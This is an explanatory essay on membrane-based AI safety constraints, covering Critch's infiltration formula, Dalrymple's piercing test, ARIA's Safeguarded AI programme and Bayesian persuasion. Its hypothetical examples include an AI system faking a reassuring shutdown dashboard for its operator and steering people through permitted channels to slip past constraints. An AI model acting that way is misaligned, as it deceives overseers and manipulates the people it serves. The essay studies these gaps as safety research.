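# Membrane-Based Safety Constraints and Influence Through Permitted Channels

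## What do membrane-based safety proposals forbid?

A membrane-based safety constraint is a rule that forbids an AI system from breaking through the boundary between a living thing's inner workings and the world around it. The idea comes from AI safety research and took its present form in 2022, when Andrew Critch published essays on what he called "boundaries". Others soon proposed building safety rules on it. Much of its appeal is that such a rule would have to specify so little. The designer would need a way to find people and a test for whether the system has broken into their minds or bodies, but would not have to define human values, as the designer of a system meant to promote those values must. People disagree about their values, change their minds about them and often cannot put them into words.

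Critch uses "boundary" to mean an approximate causal separation between regions of physical space or of something more abstract, such as a computer network. Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) gathers Critch's examples. A cell membrane separates the inside of a cell from the outside, and skin does the same for a human body. A fence around a yard separates a family's home from the neighbours, and a firewall separates a local network and its users from the rest of the internet. Critch also lists national borders and social groups that keep apart from each other. He warns that he does not mean just any constraint or social norm, although many people use the word that way in conversation. For that reason Lakin, then posting as Chipmonk (2023), often uses "membrane" instead.

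### The parts of a membrane

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) divides the world into four parts. The environment is everything outside the living system. The viscera are everything the membrane encloses, such as a person's organs, memories and thoughts. The membrane makes up the other two parts. The world acts on the system through the passive boundary, such as a person's eyes and ears, and the system acts on the world through the active boundary, as when a person speaks or moves.

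At each moment, a decision rule determines the next interior state and the next action from the current interior state, perceptions and actions. To make this a definition of living systems, Critch also requires that the decisions help to maintain the whole arrangement. A stone has a surface but makes no decisions that maintain it, so it has no membrane in his sense.

His technical name for the membrane is an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that someone who knew the blanket's complete state would learn nothing more about the inside by examining the outside. The blanket is "directed" because it has two one-way sides, and "approximate" because no real skin or fence separates anything perfectly.

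Lakin proposes measuring a breach by infiltration, the information that reaches the interior or the actions from the environment without passing through perception. A constraint built on that measure allows a neighbour to call over the fence, because the sound passes through the listener's ear before it changes what they think and how they answer. The constraint forbids using an electrode in the listener's brain to produce the same answer, because the electrode bypasses the ear.

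### What Critch, Dalrymple and Lakin want from it

Critch wants to restate the problems of AI alignment in terms of membranes. He deliberately avoids writing that humans "prefer" to have theirs respected, because he treats membranes as more basic than preferences and thinks they are probably "better able to carve reality at the joints". For example, one can leave a bacterium's membrane intact without first working out what, if anything, it prefers. In a 2022 plan for the company Encultured AI, Critch suggested that looser aims such as minimising side effects could often become the more specific aim of respecting membranes, and that the principles might carry over between species and between scales of organisation. He also applies the idea to human control of AI, arguing that a system should not reduce a person's ability to make decisions about correcting it. His wording covers interference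 with the person's perceptions as well as their actions and thoughts, so it forbids more than bypassing the senses.

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as "davidad", wants to formalise moral injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. He explained this in a dialogue with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024). He takes the division from Garrett Cullity's book *Concern, Respect, & Cooperation*. The membranes that matter to him are mainly those of humans, and to some degree those of animals, plants, nations and institutions. He says he has thought less about exclusion, but gives the example of an AI system that models people's inner workings in detail and might come to treat them as background characters. If the designers had used membranes to pick out the humans in the system's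 world model, they could define a cooperative game in which those humans count as players.

He thinks the formal work is unfinished. The existing definition relies on a single global clock that moves in discrete steps, which he calls clearly inadequate, and he would prefer to use an ordering of causes and effects. He also thinks Critch's fuller idea of "boundary protocols" would be strictly better than his own version if anyone could supply the mathematics. In his example, a patient may consent to surgery to remove a tumour, but without a protocol for consent, an overzealous protector of membranes would stop the surgeon.

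In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, Lakin tries to define safety for an agent and suggests that it could consist largely in preserving the agent's membrane. A bacterium survives only while its membrane holds, and a nation is sovereign only while nobody invades. On Lakin's account, a human mind keeps its integrity only if it can resist informational manipulation. Lakin calls the result bare minimum safety. People with intact membranes stay alive and keep control over what is inside, but they have no guarantee that anything outside will go well for them.

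The example of the mind suggests more protection than the formal work provides. In the discussion under the same post, Dalrymple replied that ordinary speech, trades and familiar kinds of advertising would not pierce a person's membrane, and he called this a weak point of the concept. In his usage, an effect pierces the membrane if it makes the model of the person as a bounded agent predict worse than it otherwise would. A person can remain just as predictable in that sense after a skilled persuader has changed their mind, so Dalrymple's test allows much of the manipulation that Lakin wants the membrane to keep out.

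### A few prohibitions in place of all human values

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (Dalrymple, 2022) gives membranes a specific role in a plan for an AI system strong enough to end the period of acute danger from AI without creating a worse danger of its own. The plan separates tasks that a single trained network would mix together. AI services first build a model of the world from scientific data, in a form that human experts can read and review, while other services help people express their wishes and prohibitions in the model's formal language. A search then looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does well by those standards. Before the policy can act in real time, a formally verified checker must establish with high confidence that it meets the safety requirements across the whole range of worlds that the model allows, and the stakeholders must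 approve it.

These proposals depend on someone being able to write down the prohibitions. Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions) holds that there is a set of features of possible futures, simple enough for humans to understand, such that keeping them all near zero is feasible with technology within reach and makes existential safety highly probable. His leading candidates for these features are violations of human membranes. He was optimistic about the hypothesis largely because Critch and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant had made progress towards formalising membranes. Lakin's *Safety First* (2024) repeats an illustration from acoustics, in which a person who understands nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

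The hypothesis concerns safety and leaves full alignment, an AI that brings about what people really want, for later. Dalrymple says he aims to specify the absence of a catastrophe and so allow more time to work on full alignment. He accepts that this limited aim has odd consequences. A rule about membranes could cover violence and pandemics, which come from outside a person, but it would probably not let the system stop people dying of cancer, which grows inside.

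Dalrymple thinks that destroying someone's entire food supply would almost surely not pierce their membrane either, so he expects to add a handful of positive goals for clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. A reader of Lakin's compilation described a harsher case, in which an AI system runs the whole economy until humanity has forgotten how to, then stops maintaining the machines and lets people die, without ever crossing a membrane. Lakin answered that breaking a promise to support people would be a kind of theft, but this helps only if the system made such a promise. Goals like Dalrymple's address the case more directly, though they add to the membrane rule rather than interpret it.

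There is less agreement on how long the prohibitions have to hold. According to a 2023 explanation of the plan, quoted by Lakin, Dalrymple is optimistic about rules that keep people safe for a few weeks until someone finds a better solution, but relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. The 2022 draft suggested that the system's top-level policy might run for decades. A rule that permits persuasion looks much weaker over decades than over weeks, since a system can try to persuade the same person many times.

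### Where the work stands in December 2026

Most of the organised work on membranes took place in early 2024. According to Lakin's update of April 2024, the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop ran from 10 to 12 February, and a five-day Mathematical Boundaries Workshop followed in Berkeley in April. Many category theorists, who study how mathematical structures fit together, attended the April workshop. The organisers hoped to develop the mathematics until it could eventually be used in real situations, but the written results were more preliminary. In the Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), a participant describes how a small group listed the key words and symbols from one talk on control theory to find out which ideas it depended on. The participant left convinced that one existing mathematical theory of systems was a natural language for the subject, which is still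 some way from a rule that a machine could check.

By then Dalrymple had moved his work to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, where he directed the Safeguarded AI programme. In a March 2024 note, he described the Open Agency Architecture draft as largely outdated by the programme's thesis and stopped using the name as a proper noun. The thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), kept the plan's general shape. A "gatekeeper" would let an autonomous AI system operate only with a proof that it met a safety specification. One sample specification requires a probability below one in ten thousand that anyone is harmed when the AI controller acts who would not have been harmed had it done nothing. The thesis leaves later users to define "harmed". A definition in terms of membranes would fit there, but the thesis never mentions membranes.

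The programme has since moved further away. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the needed skills without special funding. ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning arm and moved its £18 million budget into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In April 2026, ARIA's *Term-limited by design* announced that Dalrymple had handed the programme to Nora Ammann, who had helped shape it from the start. In the second *Safeguarded AI* thesis (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before and turns to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The work is due to end in late 2027.

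As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £59 million in backing for the programme, Dalrymple as Technical Advisor, and eight cybersecurity projects worth £22 million. Ammann's thesis still provides for limits on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, but it leaves harm undefined. The thesis does not include membranes in Critch's sense. The closest example is a firewall, which is on Critch's list of membranes. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between pieces of critical infrastructure. It would protect machines from intruders but would not limit what an AI system may do to a person's mind.

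The idea still attracts interest. A post titled *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* linked to Lakin's summary of the mathematics, *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, as recently as December 2025. But the membrane constraint remains a proposal with a definition and some worked examples, and the best-funded programme from the same plans is building something else.

### Why every membrane lets something through

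People need air and food from outside, and they need other people to tell them things and offer them work. Cells also have to take things in, and a commenter on Lakin's post about safety pointed out that many viruses enter a cell because the cell lets them in, as it does nutrients. The commenter asked what would make the virus a violation of the membrane but not the nutrient, given that the theory is supposed to do without preferences. A commenter on the dialogue with Dalrymple raised a similar problem about amounts, asking how much of a toxin one may feed somebody before it counts as a violation, and whether the carbon dioxide in one's breath is acceptable.

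Another critic of Lakin's post argued that if the membrane is drawn narrowly, it is easy to describe ways of ruining a person without touching it. But if it includes the person's entire state, people pierce each other's membranes constantly, so the constraint depends entirely on consent and the membrane adds nothing. The critic concluded that no reasonably precise definition could be useful and also come close to guaranteeing safety. Nobody in the thread proved that, as another participant pointed out. Still, it is hard to avoid the narrower conclusion that every workable membrane has permitted channels, which are routes of influence, such as speech, surroundings and offers, that the constraint has to allow.

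An AI system whose goal depends on what people do has a reason to influence them through permitted channels, and forbidding one method leaves that goal in place. The system may then turn to the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the option most like the forbidden one that the wording of the prohibition doesn't cover. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* lists this among the standard concerns about AI systems that obey constraints while pursuing long-term aims. For example, a system that needs somebody's signature and may not tamper with their brain can still choose what they read in the week before they sign.

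## Why does influence through the senses not count as crossing a membrane?

Critch's formula for a membrane crossing excludes whatever the person is already perceiving and counts only what reaches them some other way. A system that picks what somebody reads in the week before they sign therefore does not cross their membrane.

### How to calculate infiltration

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* describes the world as a series of moments. At each moment $t$, $V_t$ is the state of the person's interior (V for viscera), $A_t$ is the active boundary, or what they are doing, $P_t$ is the passive boundary, or what they are perceiving, and $E_t$ is the environment, meaning everything else. Infiltration is then

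$$\mathrm{Infil}(\phi) = \mathrm{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

The conditional mutual information $I(X; Y \mid Z)$, measured in bits, is the amount by which learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$ for someone who already knows $Z$. Here $X$ is the person's next interior state and next action, $Y$ is the present environment, and $Z$ is the person's present interior, action and perception. The symbol $\phi$ is a probability distribution over whole histories of the world.

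$\mathrm{Agg}$ combines the values for all the moments into one number. Critch leaves open whether it should be an average, an average that discounts later moments, or a maximum, and the choice can greatly change the result. If one bit gets in during one moment out of a thousand, infiltration is 1 bit under the maximum and 0.001 bits under the plain average.

To see why perception drops out, write $H$ for uncertainty:

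$$I(X; E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t) = H(X \mid V_t, A_t, P_t) - H(X \mid V_t, A_t, P_t, E_t)$$

Suppose the person follows a decision rule, so that what they think and do next depends only on their present interior, actions and perceptions, perhaps with some randomness of their own. Then someone who knows those three things can't predict the person's next thoughts and actions any better by also learning the state of the environment, so the two uncertainties are equal and their difference is zero. This is true however $P_t$ came about, even if a very capable system chose every detail of it for its effect on the person.

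In a simple example, a person buys a product only if a one-bit message says "scarce", and the seller chooses the message by tossing a fair coin. At moment 0 the result of the toss exists only in the environment, at moment 1 the buyer sees the message, and at moment 2 the buyer acts on it. Before the toss, the chance of a purchase is 50%, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty. Anyone who knows the result can predict the purchase with certainty, which leaves 0 bits. The seller's earlier choice and the purchase therefore share 1 − 0 = 1 bit of information, the maximum for a yes-or-no decision.

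For infiltration, the step that matters is from moment 1 to moment 2. Someone who knows what message the buyer is reading can already predict the purchase, so also learning that the warehouse is full, or that the seller remembers the toss, removes no uncertainty. The step therefore contributes 0 − 0 = 0 bits. The step before it also contributes 0 bits, because the toss has not yet affected the buyer's interior or actions. Infiltration is therefore 0 under every choice of $\mathrm{Agg}$, even though the seller controls the purchase completely. This result doesn't depend on whether the product really is scarce.

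The seller could instead use a tasteless drug that makes people want the product when they otherwise would not. The seller tosses the coin and, on heads, slips the drug into the buyer's drink. The buyer can't perceive any difference, so their perceptions leave 1 bit of uncertainty about what they will want next. Learning what is in the glass removes that uncertainty, so infiltration for that step is 1 bit. The seller has as much control over the purchase as with the message, but the drug's influence bypasses the senses.

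*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* illustrates the permitted route with light entering someone's eyes, which then signal the brain. A commenter on that post objected that it "doesn't help very much" to know that an attacker can get in only through the exposed surface. The objection seems right for an AI system whose main contact with people is conversation, since conversation reaches them through that surface.

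The same commenter described a stranger case in which the person receives no message. Someone who tries to understand a powerful system builds a mental model of it, and that model might mislead them or even take them over, much as a programmer might reconstruct malware from clues and then run it at home. A limit on how the environment acts on the interior cannot prevent this, because the harm comes from the person's own reasoning.

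The result also depends on which parts of the membrane count as perception. Scott Garrabrant, commenting on Part 3a, doubted that the membrane divides cleanly into an active and a passive part, since the interior and the environment may both control some features, and neither may control others. Critch suggested using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to estimate which side has more control over each feature. Garrabrant found this interesting but too approximate for his taste.

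His doubt matters in practice. Suppose someone takes another person's hand and guides it to sign a contract. If the position of the hand is an action, an outside force has directly determined that action, and infiltration is positive. If it is something the signer perceives through touch, the force has acted through the senses, which the definition permits.

### What the decision rule adds

Critch's definition of a living system asks for more than low infiltration. The system must also make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going, and he has a way of checking this. He takes a decision rule $r$ and measures its description error, which is how badly $r$ predicts what the system really does next. One of his suggested measures is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, roughly the extra surprise in store for someone who predicts from the rule instead of from the true probabilities. On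 that measure, the error at any moment splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{error of } r \;=\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big) \;+\; \text{misfit of } r$$

The misfit is the distance between $r$ and the best possible prediction from the person's interior, actions and perceptions alone. Neither infiltration nor the misfit can be negative, so if the error is zero at every moment, infiltration must be zero too, as Critch states in the post. The reverse does not follow, because infiltration can be zero while the misfit is large if the person has stopped working as $r$ describes.

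For this reason, a constraint on description error would forbid more than a constraint on infiltration alone. Suppose a system talks a hiker into crossing a frozen lake where the ice is too thin to hold them. The conversation contributes no infiltration, but once the hiker has drowned, the rule that used to describe them no longer fits, and the error is large. Somebody would still have to trace the death back to the conversation, and they couldn't do this with the infiltration formula because it only compares one moment with the next.

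The extra protection is small when the person survives. A decision rule takes the interior as one of its inputs, and beliefs and desires are part of the interior, so they can change while the rule stays the same. Critch gives an example rule in which a system updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, stores the result and picks at random among the options that come close to maximising expected utility. Someone who received only carefully selected evidence could end up badly wrong about the world while always following that rule. The buyer who obeys every "scarce" message also fits their rule perfectly, but Critch warns that description error does not measure how well a system decides.

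Critch pairs the decision rule with a "situation rule", which predicts the environment and the person's perceptions without looking inside the person. The situation rule stays accurate only while the surroundings remain hospitable, and he holds that an organism survives only if both rules keep working. A constraint that also protected the situation rule might rule out destroying somebody's food supply. But hospitable surroundings can still steer people. For example, a shop can keep its customers warm and well fed while arranging its shelves to influence what they buy.

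### The wider boundary in Critch's later essay

Two months after publishing the formula, Critch (2022) used the idea in *«Boundaries», Part 3b* in ways that the formula does not support. The essay discusses corrigibility. An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such a system must let people reach in and change it, but also respect a boundary around their ability to decide whether to do so. Critch, who credits Garrabrant with suggesting this part, counts "messing with the human's perceptions, actions, or viscera (thoughts)" as a violation if it reduces the person's autonomy in deciding on corrections.

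An operator might watch a dashboard to decide whether to shut down an AI system, and the system might make the dashboard look falsely reassuring. Under the formula, this is not a crossing, because the false picture reaches the operator through their eyes. Under Part 3b, it is a violation if it diminishes the operator's autonomy. Critch says that approximate directed Markov blankets can make autonomy precise, but the calculation in Part 3a discards the influence that matters in this case, so whether it is a violation has to be judged from the wording about autonomy alone.

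A designer could try to remove the conflict by drawing the membrane further out, so that it encloses the operator, the dashboard and the wiring, and only the sensors count as perception. Altering the display by bypassing the sensors would then count as infiltration. This is an improvement, but the system could still behave well only when a sensor was pointed at it.

The same essay treats other kinds of indirect interference as violations. People make decisions with simplified models of the world, and a model is useful if its predictions roughly match a simplified description of what really happens. An AI system that made those predictions fail would take away people's ability to choose actions for their effects, which Critch calls "a kind of boundary violation". For example, a shopper may rely on reviews because well-reviewed products are usually good. A system that floods the shop's website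 with fake reviews makes them unreliable without touching the shopper.

Critch also describes letting somebody change one's preferences as a way of opening a boundary, even though such changes often happen in ordinary conversation. He does not want to forbid them, because people get along more easily when their preferences converge. The difficulty he sees is that there are good rules for when to update beliefs, such as Bayes' theorem, but he knows of none for preferences. The formula cannot provide such rules, because it gives the same result for every change that arrives through the senses.

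### Dalrymple's test and the seven cases

Dalrymple defines piercing a membrane in terms of prediction. In a reply under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, he explains that a membrane divides up a causal model, which is itself a simplification of a more detailed physical model. He then compares two versions of the causal model. In the boundary version, the environment can influence the interior only through perception. The augmented version divides the world in the same way but allows influence in any direction. An act pierces the membrane if it makes the boundary version predict worse, relative to the best augmented version, than it would have without the act.

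This is close to Critch's description error, and it too can reflect a misfit as well as infiltration. The important difference is that it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which Critch's formula does not do. A commenter asked about seven cases, and Dalrymple gave a verdict on each.

| Case | Does it pierce the membrane? | Dalrymple's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Ordinary speech arrives by the usual route through the senses |
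| Destroying all their food sources | Almost surely not | Separate positive goals would have to cover this |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help has no counterfactual impact |
| Sealing their house in concrete with them inside | Probably | The model predicts that people can walk to nearby streets |
| Giving them free food that they would have bought anyway | Probably not | They keep the usual control over whether to accept it |
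| Offering a bad trade that they will accept because of an advertisement they just saw | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency that it did not corrupt |
| Showing them the advertisement oneself | Maybe | It depends on whether a model of typical human interactions predicts the effect well |

Dalrymple sees no fundamental difference between sound and physical contact. For both, crossing the membrane depends on whether the effect travels along a path that the model contains. A sound could pierce the membrane if it caused damage or went beyond the "operating conditions" that the model covers. Certain superstimuli, which are artificial inputs that provoke a stronger response than anything natural, would go beyond those conditions.

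The concrete house shows that the test covers some interference with a person's surroundings, and that its verdict depends heavily on what the model predicts. Dalrymple adds that if the person is effectively a prisoner already, adding more concrete causes no additional error and so does not pierce the membrane. The test would therefore give less protection to people who have little freedom to begin with.

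Infiltration is less clear in the case of the house because it depends on how actions are described. If actions are muscle movements, the person inside can still make all of them, and the wall affects the person only through what they see and feel, so infiltration is zero. If "walking to the next street" is an action, the wall determines whether it happens, so infiltration is positive. The formula does not specify which description a designer should use.

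Other commenters questioned the harsher verdicts. One asked whether withholding the cure would still be acceptable if the disease was about to break through the membrane and the cure would prevent it. It would be under Dalrymple's definition, which limits what a system may do but doesn't require it to defend people. Another commenter suggested that the food sources might be safe if membranes extended to property rights. The commenter who had asked about the seven cases pointed out that the food belongs to a farmer.

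The advertisement example illustrates the weak point that Dalrymple concedes. Only an unprecedented superstimulus would pierce the membrane, but he considers familiar advertising "already pretty bad" and wants additional criteria to prevent psychological harm, including harm from persuasion far beyond human skill. One criterion he mentions would forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all.

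His verdict on the bad trade makes the weakness worse, because it allows a system to exploit a susceptibility that someone else's advertisement has just created, as long as the system did not create it. A pricing system could wait for the marketing department's next campaign. The pricing system and the marketing department would each stay within the rule, and the customer would be no better off than if one system had done both jobs.

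### A virus and a nutrient

A virus that a cell lets in through its normal entrance is a good test of both definitions. Lakin's *Formalizing* post lists airborne viruses among the things that leak through a person's membrane, and contrasts piercing a bacterium's membrane with entering through its gates and ion channels. Many viruses use such a gate by attaching to a receptor that serves some other purpose.

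Infiltration does not distinguish the virus from the nutrient. If $P_t$ records exactly what is attached to the receptor, perception already contains all the relevant information, and both score zero. If $P_t$ records only that something has attached, both can score above zero, because learning what it was would help predict the inside of the cell. A virus may score higher than a sugar molecule because its genes carry more information, but the amount of information is a poor guide to harm. In Critch's own example of a peaceful crossing, two paramecia exchange DNA, which also carries a lot of information, and he sees no violation because each opens up according to its own decision rule.

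The requirement that the cell's decision rule survive is better at separating a virus from a nutrient. A virus that makes the cell copy it until the cell bursts ends the rule, while a nutrient helps the rule continue. This answers the commenter who asked how to tell the two apart without mentioning preferences, at least for a virus that kills. A dormant virus is harder to classify, because Critch judges the fit of a rule over a chosen period, and the virus may do nothing until that period is over.

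Dalrymple's test gives a similar result for a different reason. A model of healthy cells would predict an infected cell badly and a fed cell well, so the virus pierces the membrane and the nutrient does not. This result depends on building the model from healthy cells. If infection were so common that a model of a typical cell included it, the virus would add little prediction error. Advertising is already in much the same position, because people have lived with it for so long that a good model of ordinary human life predicts its effects.

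### Which histories count?

Calculating infiltration with Critch's formula requires specifying $\phi$, the distribution over histories. In the drug example, infiltration was 1 bit because the seller used a fair coin. If the seller drugs one customer in a hundred, it falls to about 0.08 bits, and at one in a million it is about 0.00002 bits. If the seller drugs every customer, infiltration is zero, because anyone who knows $\phi$ already knows what is in the glass.

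A seller can also get a score of zero by drugging the customer openly. Suppose the customer always sees a syringe before an injection and never sees one otherwise. The sight of the syringe then predicts the drug's effect perfectly, so the environment adds no further information, even though the drug still acts directly on the body. The measure fails in both cases because mutual information measures which things vary together in $\phi$, not what would have happened if the seller had acted differently.

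In Part 3a, Critch derives $\phi$ by starting with a distribution over the world's initial states and applying the world's true laws of change. Nobody knows either of these in full, so a designer would have to estimate them, and different estimates can put the membrane in different places.

One critic of the definition worked through this problem with Lenia, a computer simulation in which stable patterns glide across a grid. If $\phi$ contains only a single glider in an empty world, many arbitrary ways of dividing up the grid will have low infiltration because so little happens. Adding bullets and making food scarce removes these accidental membranes and picks out a pattern that stays intact under such threats. But then somebody has to decide which dangers are realistic. The critic concluded that the definition should start from a causal model of the stable mechanisms in the world, and should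 test for a membrane by what happens when someone intervenes on those mechanisms.

*Part 3b* argues that membranes are fairly objective because different observers can often find them by counting bits of mutual information. The choice of $\phi$ weakens this claim, since observers who expect different histories will count different numbers of bits. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a commentary on the use of Markov blankets in the tradition of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, similarly concludes that the blanket is "in the eye of the beholder", because a thinking system needs a causal picture of where it ends and the world begins to work out the consequences of its own actions. It also argues that loose definitions obscure the difference between observing a system and intervening in it.

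These difficulties are more serious when an AI system searches for inputs that get results. A distribution based on the past gives almost no weight to inputs that nobody has tried, so if one of them could damage a person's mind directly, it would hardly affect the average. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* notes that all real boundaries leak and suggests tolerating a small amount, $\varepsilon$, of mutual information. Some tolerance is probably unavoidable, but a rare enough breach would stay within $\varepsilon$.

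The designer could instead calculate $\phi$ from what the system plans to do. A dangerous input that the system intends to use often would then be weighted properly. But a system that planned to use it every time would be like the seller who drugs every customer, and could again score zero. To work, the calculation would have to compare the system's plan with other things it might have done, as Dalrymple's test does. Lakin suggests that a system could find membranes through causal discovery, which infers from data what causes what. He recalls a researcher answering roughly "possibly" when he asked whether such methods could find agents in the real world.

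Dalrymple's test has an advantage with strange inputs. If a flickering image produces behaviour that no model of ordinary people predicts, the error rises and the image counts as piercing. But this only works if the model is fairly crude. Because the image acts through the eyes, a model good enough to predict how people respond to it would show no extra error. The test would therefore forbid less as models improve. A designer could deliberately keep the model crude, but would then have to decide which human responses it should fail to predict, which is close to deciding which kinds of influence are bad.

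A capable system may not need strange inputs. It could write thousands of ordinary messages, predict how a particular person would respond to each, and send the one it expected to work best. The person might well have received the same message from a friend, and would respond to it just as the model predicts.

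## How far can information, surroundings and offers steer someone?

Ordinary messages can easily mislead a careless reader. Someone who reasons correctly, checks every claim and knows what the sender wants is much harder to steer, and is therefore a better test of how much influence a membrane constraint permits. For decades, economists and game theorists have studied how such people can be influenced, usually by prosecutors, sellers or network managers. In their models, a person can reason correctly and still make the choice someone else wanted, because someone else chose the evidence or the terms.

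### Choosing what someone finds out

The main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict a defendant, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially put the chance of guilt at 30%. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, what forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

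With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. But the prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt for three in every seven innocent defendants. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
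| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the result points to guilt, the judge works out that 30 of the 60 such defendants are guilty. That is exactly 50%, so she convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty.

Her reasoning is correct. Bayes' theorem requires only that her possible beliefs after the investigation average out to the belief she started with, and they do: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. The prosecutor can choose any set of beliefs with that average. He gains nothing by raising her belief above 50%, because she already convicts at 50%. He also gains nothing by leaving her in doubt about the people she acquits, so he makes her certain that they are innocent.

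The judge gets no benefit from the prosecutor's investigation. If she had acquitted everyone without it, she would have been right about the 70 innocent defendants. With it, she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants, which is again 70. Her 30 mistakes now send innocent people to prison instead of letting guilty people go free.

To generalise the example, write $\mu$ for the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty, $\mu_0$ for her starting belief and $\hat v(\mu)$ for the prosecutor's expected payoff when she acts on $\mu$. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the most he can achieve is $V(\mu_0)$, where $V$ is the lowest concave curve that never falls below $\hat v$. In the example, $\hat v$ is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs at or above 0.5, so $V$ rises in a straight line, $V(\mu) = 2\mu$, until it reaches 1 at $\mu = 0.5$. At the judge's starting belief of 0.3,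 this gives $V(0.3) = 0.6$.

If the judge instead convicts only when the chance of guilt is at least $t$, the same construction gives a maximum conviction rate of $0.3/t$, as long as $t$ is above 0.3. A judge who insists on 90% certainty convicts at most one defendant in three, barely more than the 30% convicted after a perfect investigation. A high standard of proof therefore limits how far the judge can be steered, but people seldom apply one when they decide whether to try a product or open a link.

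The prosecutor's gain also depends on the judge having only two options. If a donor gives to a charity in proportion to the chance that it does any good, their average donation will be the same however anybody designs the evidence, because their average belief is the same. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when the receiver has a limited number of options, a sender can almost always gain if there is anything they would want the receiver to know. With very many options, the gain may become tiny. Voting, signing and buying usually offer few options, so a sender can expect to gain in such decisions.

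Kamenica and Gentzkow find that aligning a sender's aims more closely with the receiver's can reduce how much the sender communicates.

### When can the judge rely on the report?

The calculation works only if the prosecutor can't change the result afterwards. If he could announce "guilty" whatever he found, he would always do so, and the judge would ignore him. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit this is a strong assumption but argue that many real situations come close to it. American prosecutors have to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Researchers have to register a drug trial before it starts. A software company that offers a limited trial version lets customers see the result for themselves. The calculation still works if the sender hides some results, provided the receiver knows what investigation took place and can verify whatever the sender discloses.

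An AI system could easily meet this condition. An assistant that runs a product test while its user watches is committed in the same way as the software company, and can still choose which test to run.

The commitment doesn't have to be perfect, either. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a central bank's report that goes out as designed with some probability and otherwise contains whatever a political leader wants. Readers can't tell which has happened. Suppose the prosecutor's report is genuine 80% of the time and is replaced with a finding of guilt the rest of the time. He can compensate by making the genuine investigation more accurate, so that it points to guilt for two in seven innocent defendants instead of three in seven. The judge again sees 60 results that point to guilt, half of them correct, and she convicts 60 people. This works as long as the report is genuine at least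 four-sevenths of the time, or about 57%. Below that, even a perfect genuine investigation can't make up for the false reports, and the judge convicts nobody.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication with the same receiver would gain the sender more, even one that allowed lying. Communication can therefore get this judge to convict at most 60 percent of defendants. The limit holds because she knows how the prosecutor selects his evidence. If she took every result at face value, an investigation that always pointed to guilt could make her convict all 100 defendants.

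Other departures from the model favour the receiver. The prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge exactly on the borderline, so if she secretly requires 51%, she convicts nobody. A prosecutor who is unsure of her standard has to leave a margin, and if he aims for 60% certainty, he gets at most 50 convictions. He also needs to control what she learns, and Kamenica and Gentzkow note that an unexpected witness could upset his plan. Someone who gets most of their information from a single assistant is less likely to come across such outside evidence than someone who reads widely.

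### Changing what is easy

A person's surroundings can affect their decisions even if they learn nothing new. Suppose changing pension funds takes an hour of paperwork, and an employee values that hour at £30. If the better fund would gain them £20, they are right to stay in the fund their employer chose. If the employer adds a second hour of paperwork, they are right to stay unless the gain is more than £60. In this simple model, the effort of leaving limits how far the default can steer someone who reasons well, and whoever designs the surroundings also sets that effort.

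Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised such methods as "nudges". A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people do, without forbidding any option or changing the financial incentives much. Examples include defaults, reminders, simpler forms and letters that tell people what their neighbours do.

Nudges had a smaller average effect in government trials than in trials published in academic journals. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials from journals with 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, by two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States. The average nudge increased the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 1.4 percentage points in the government trials, compared with 8.7 points in the journal trials.

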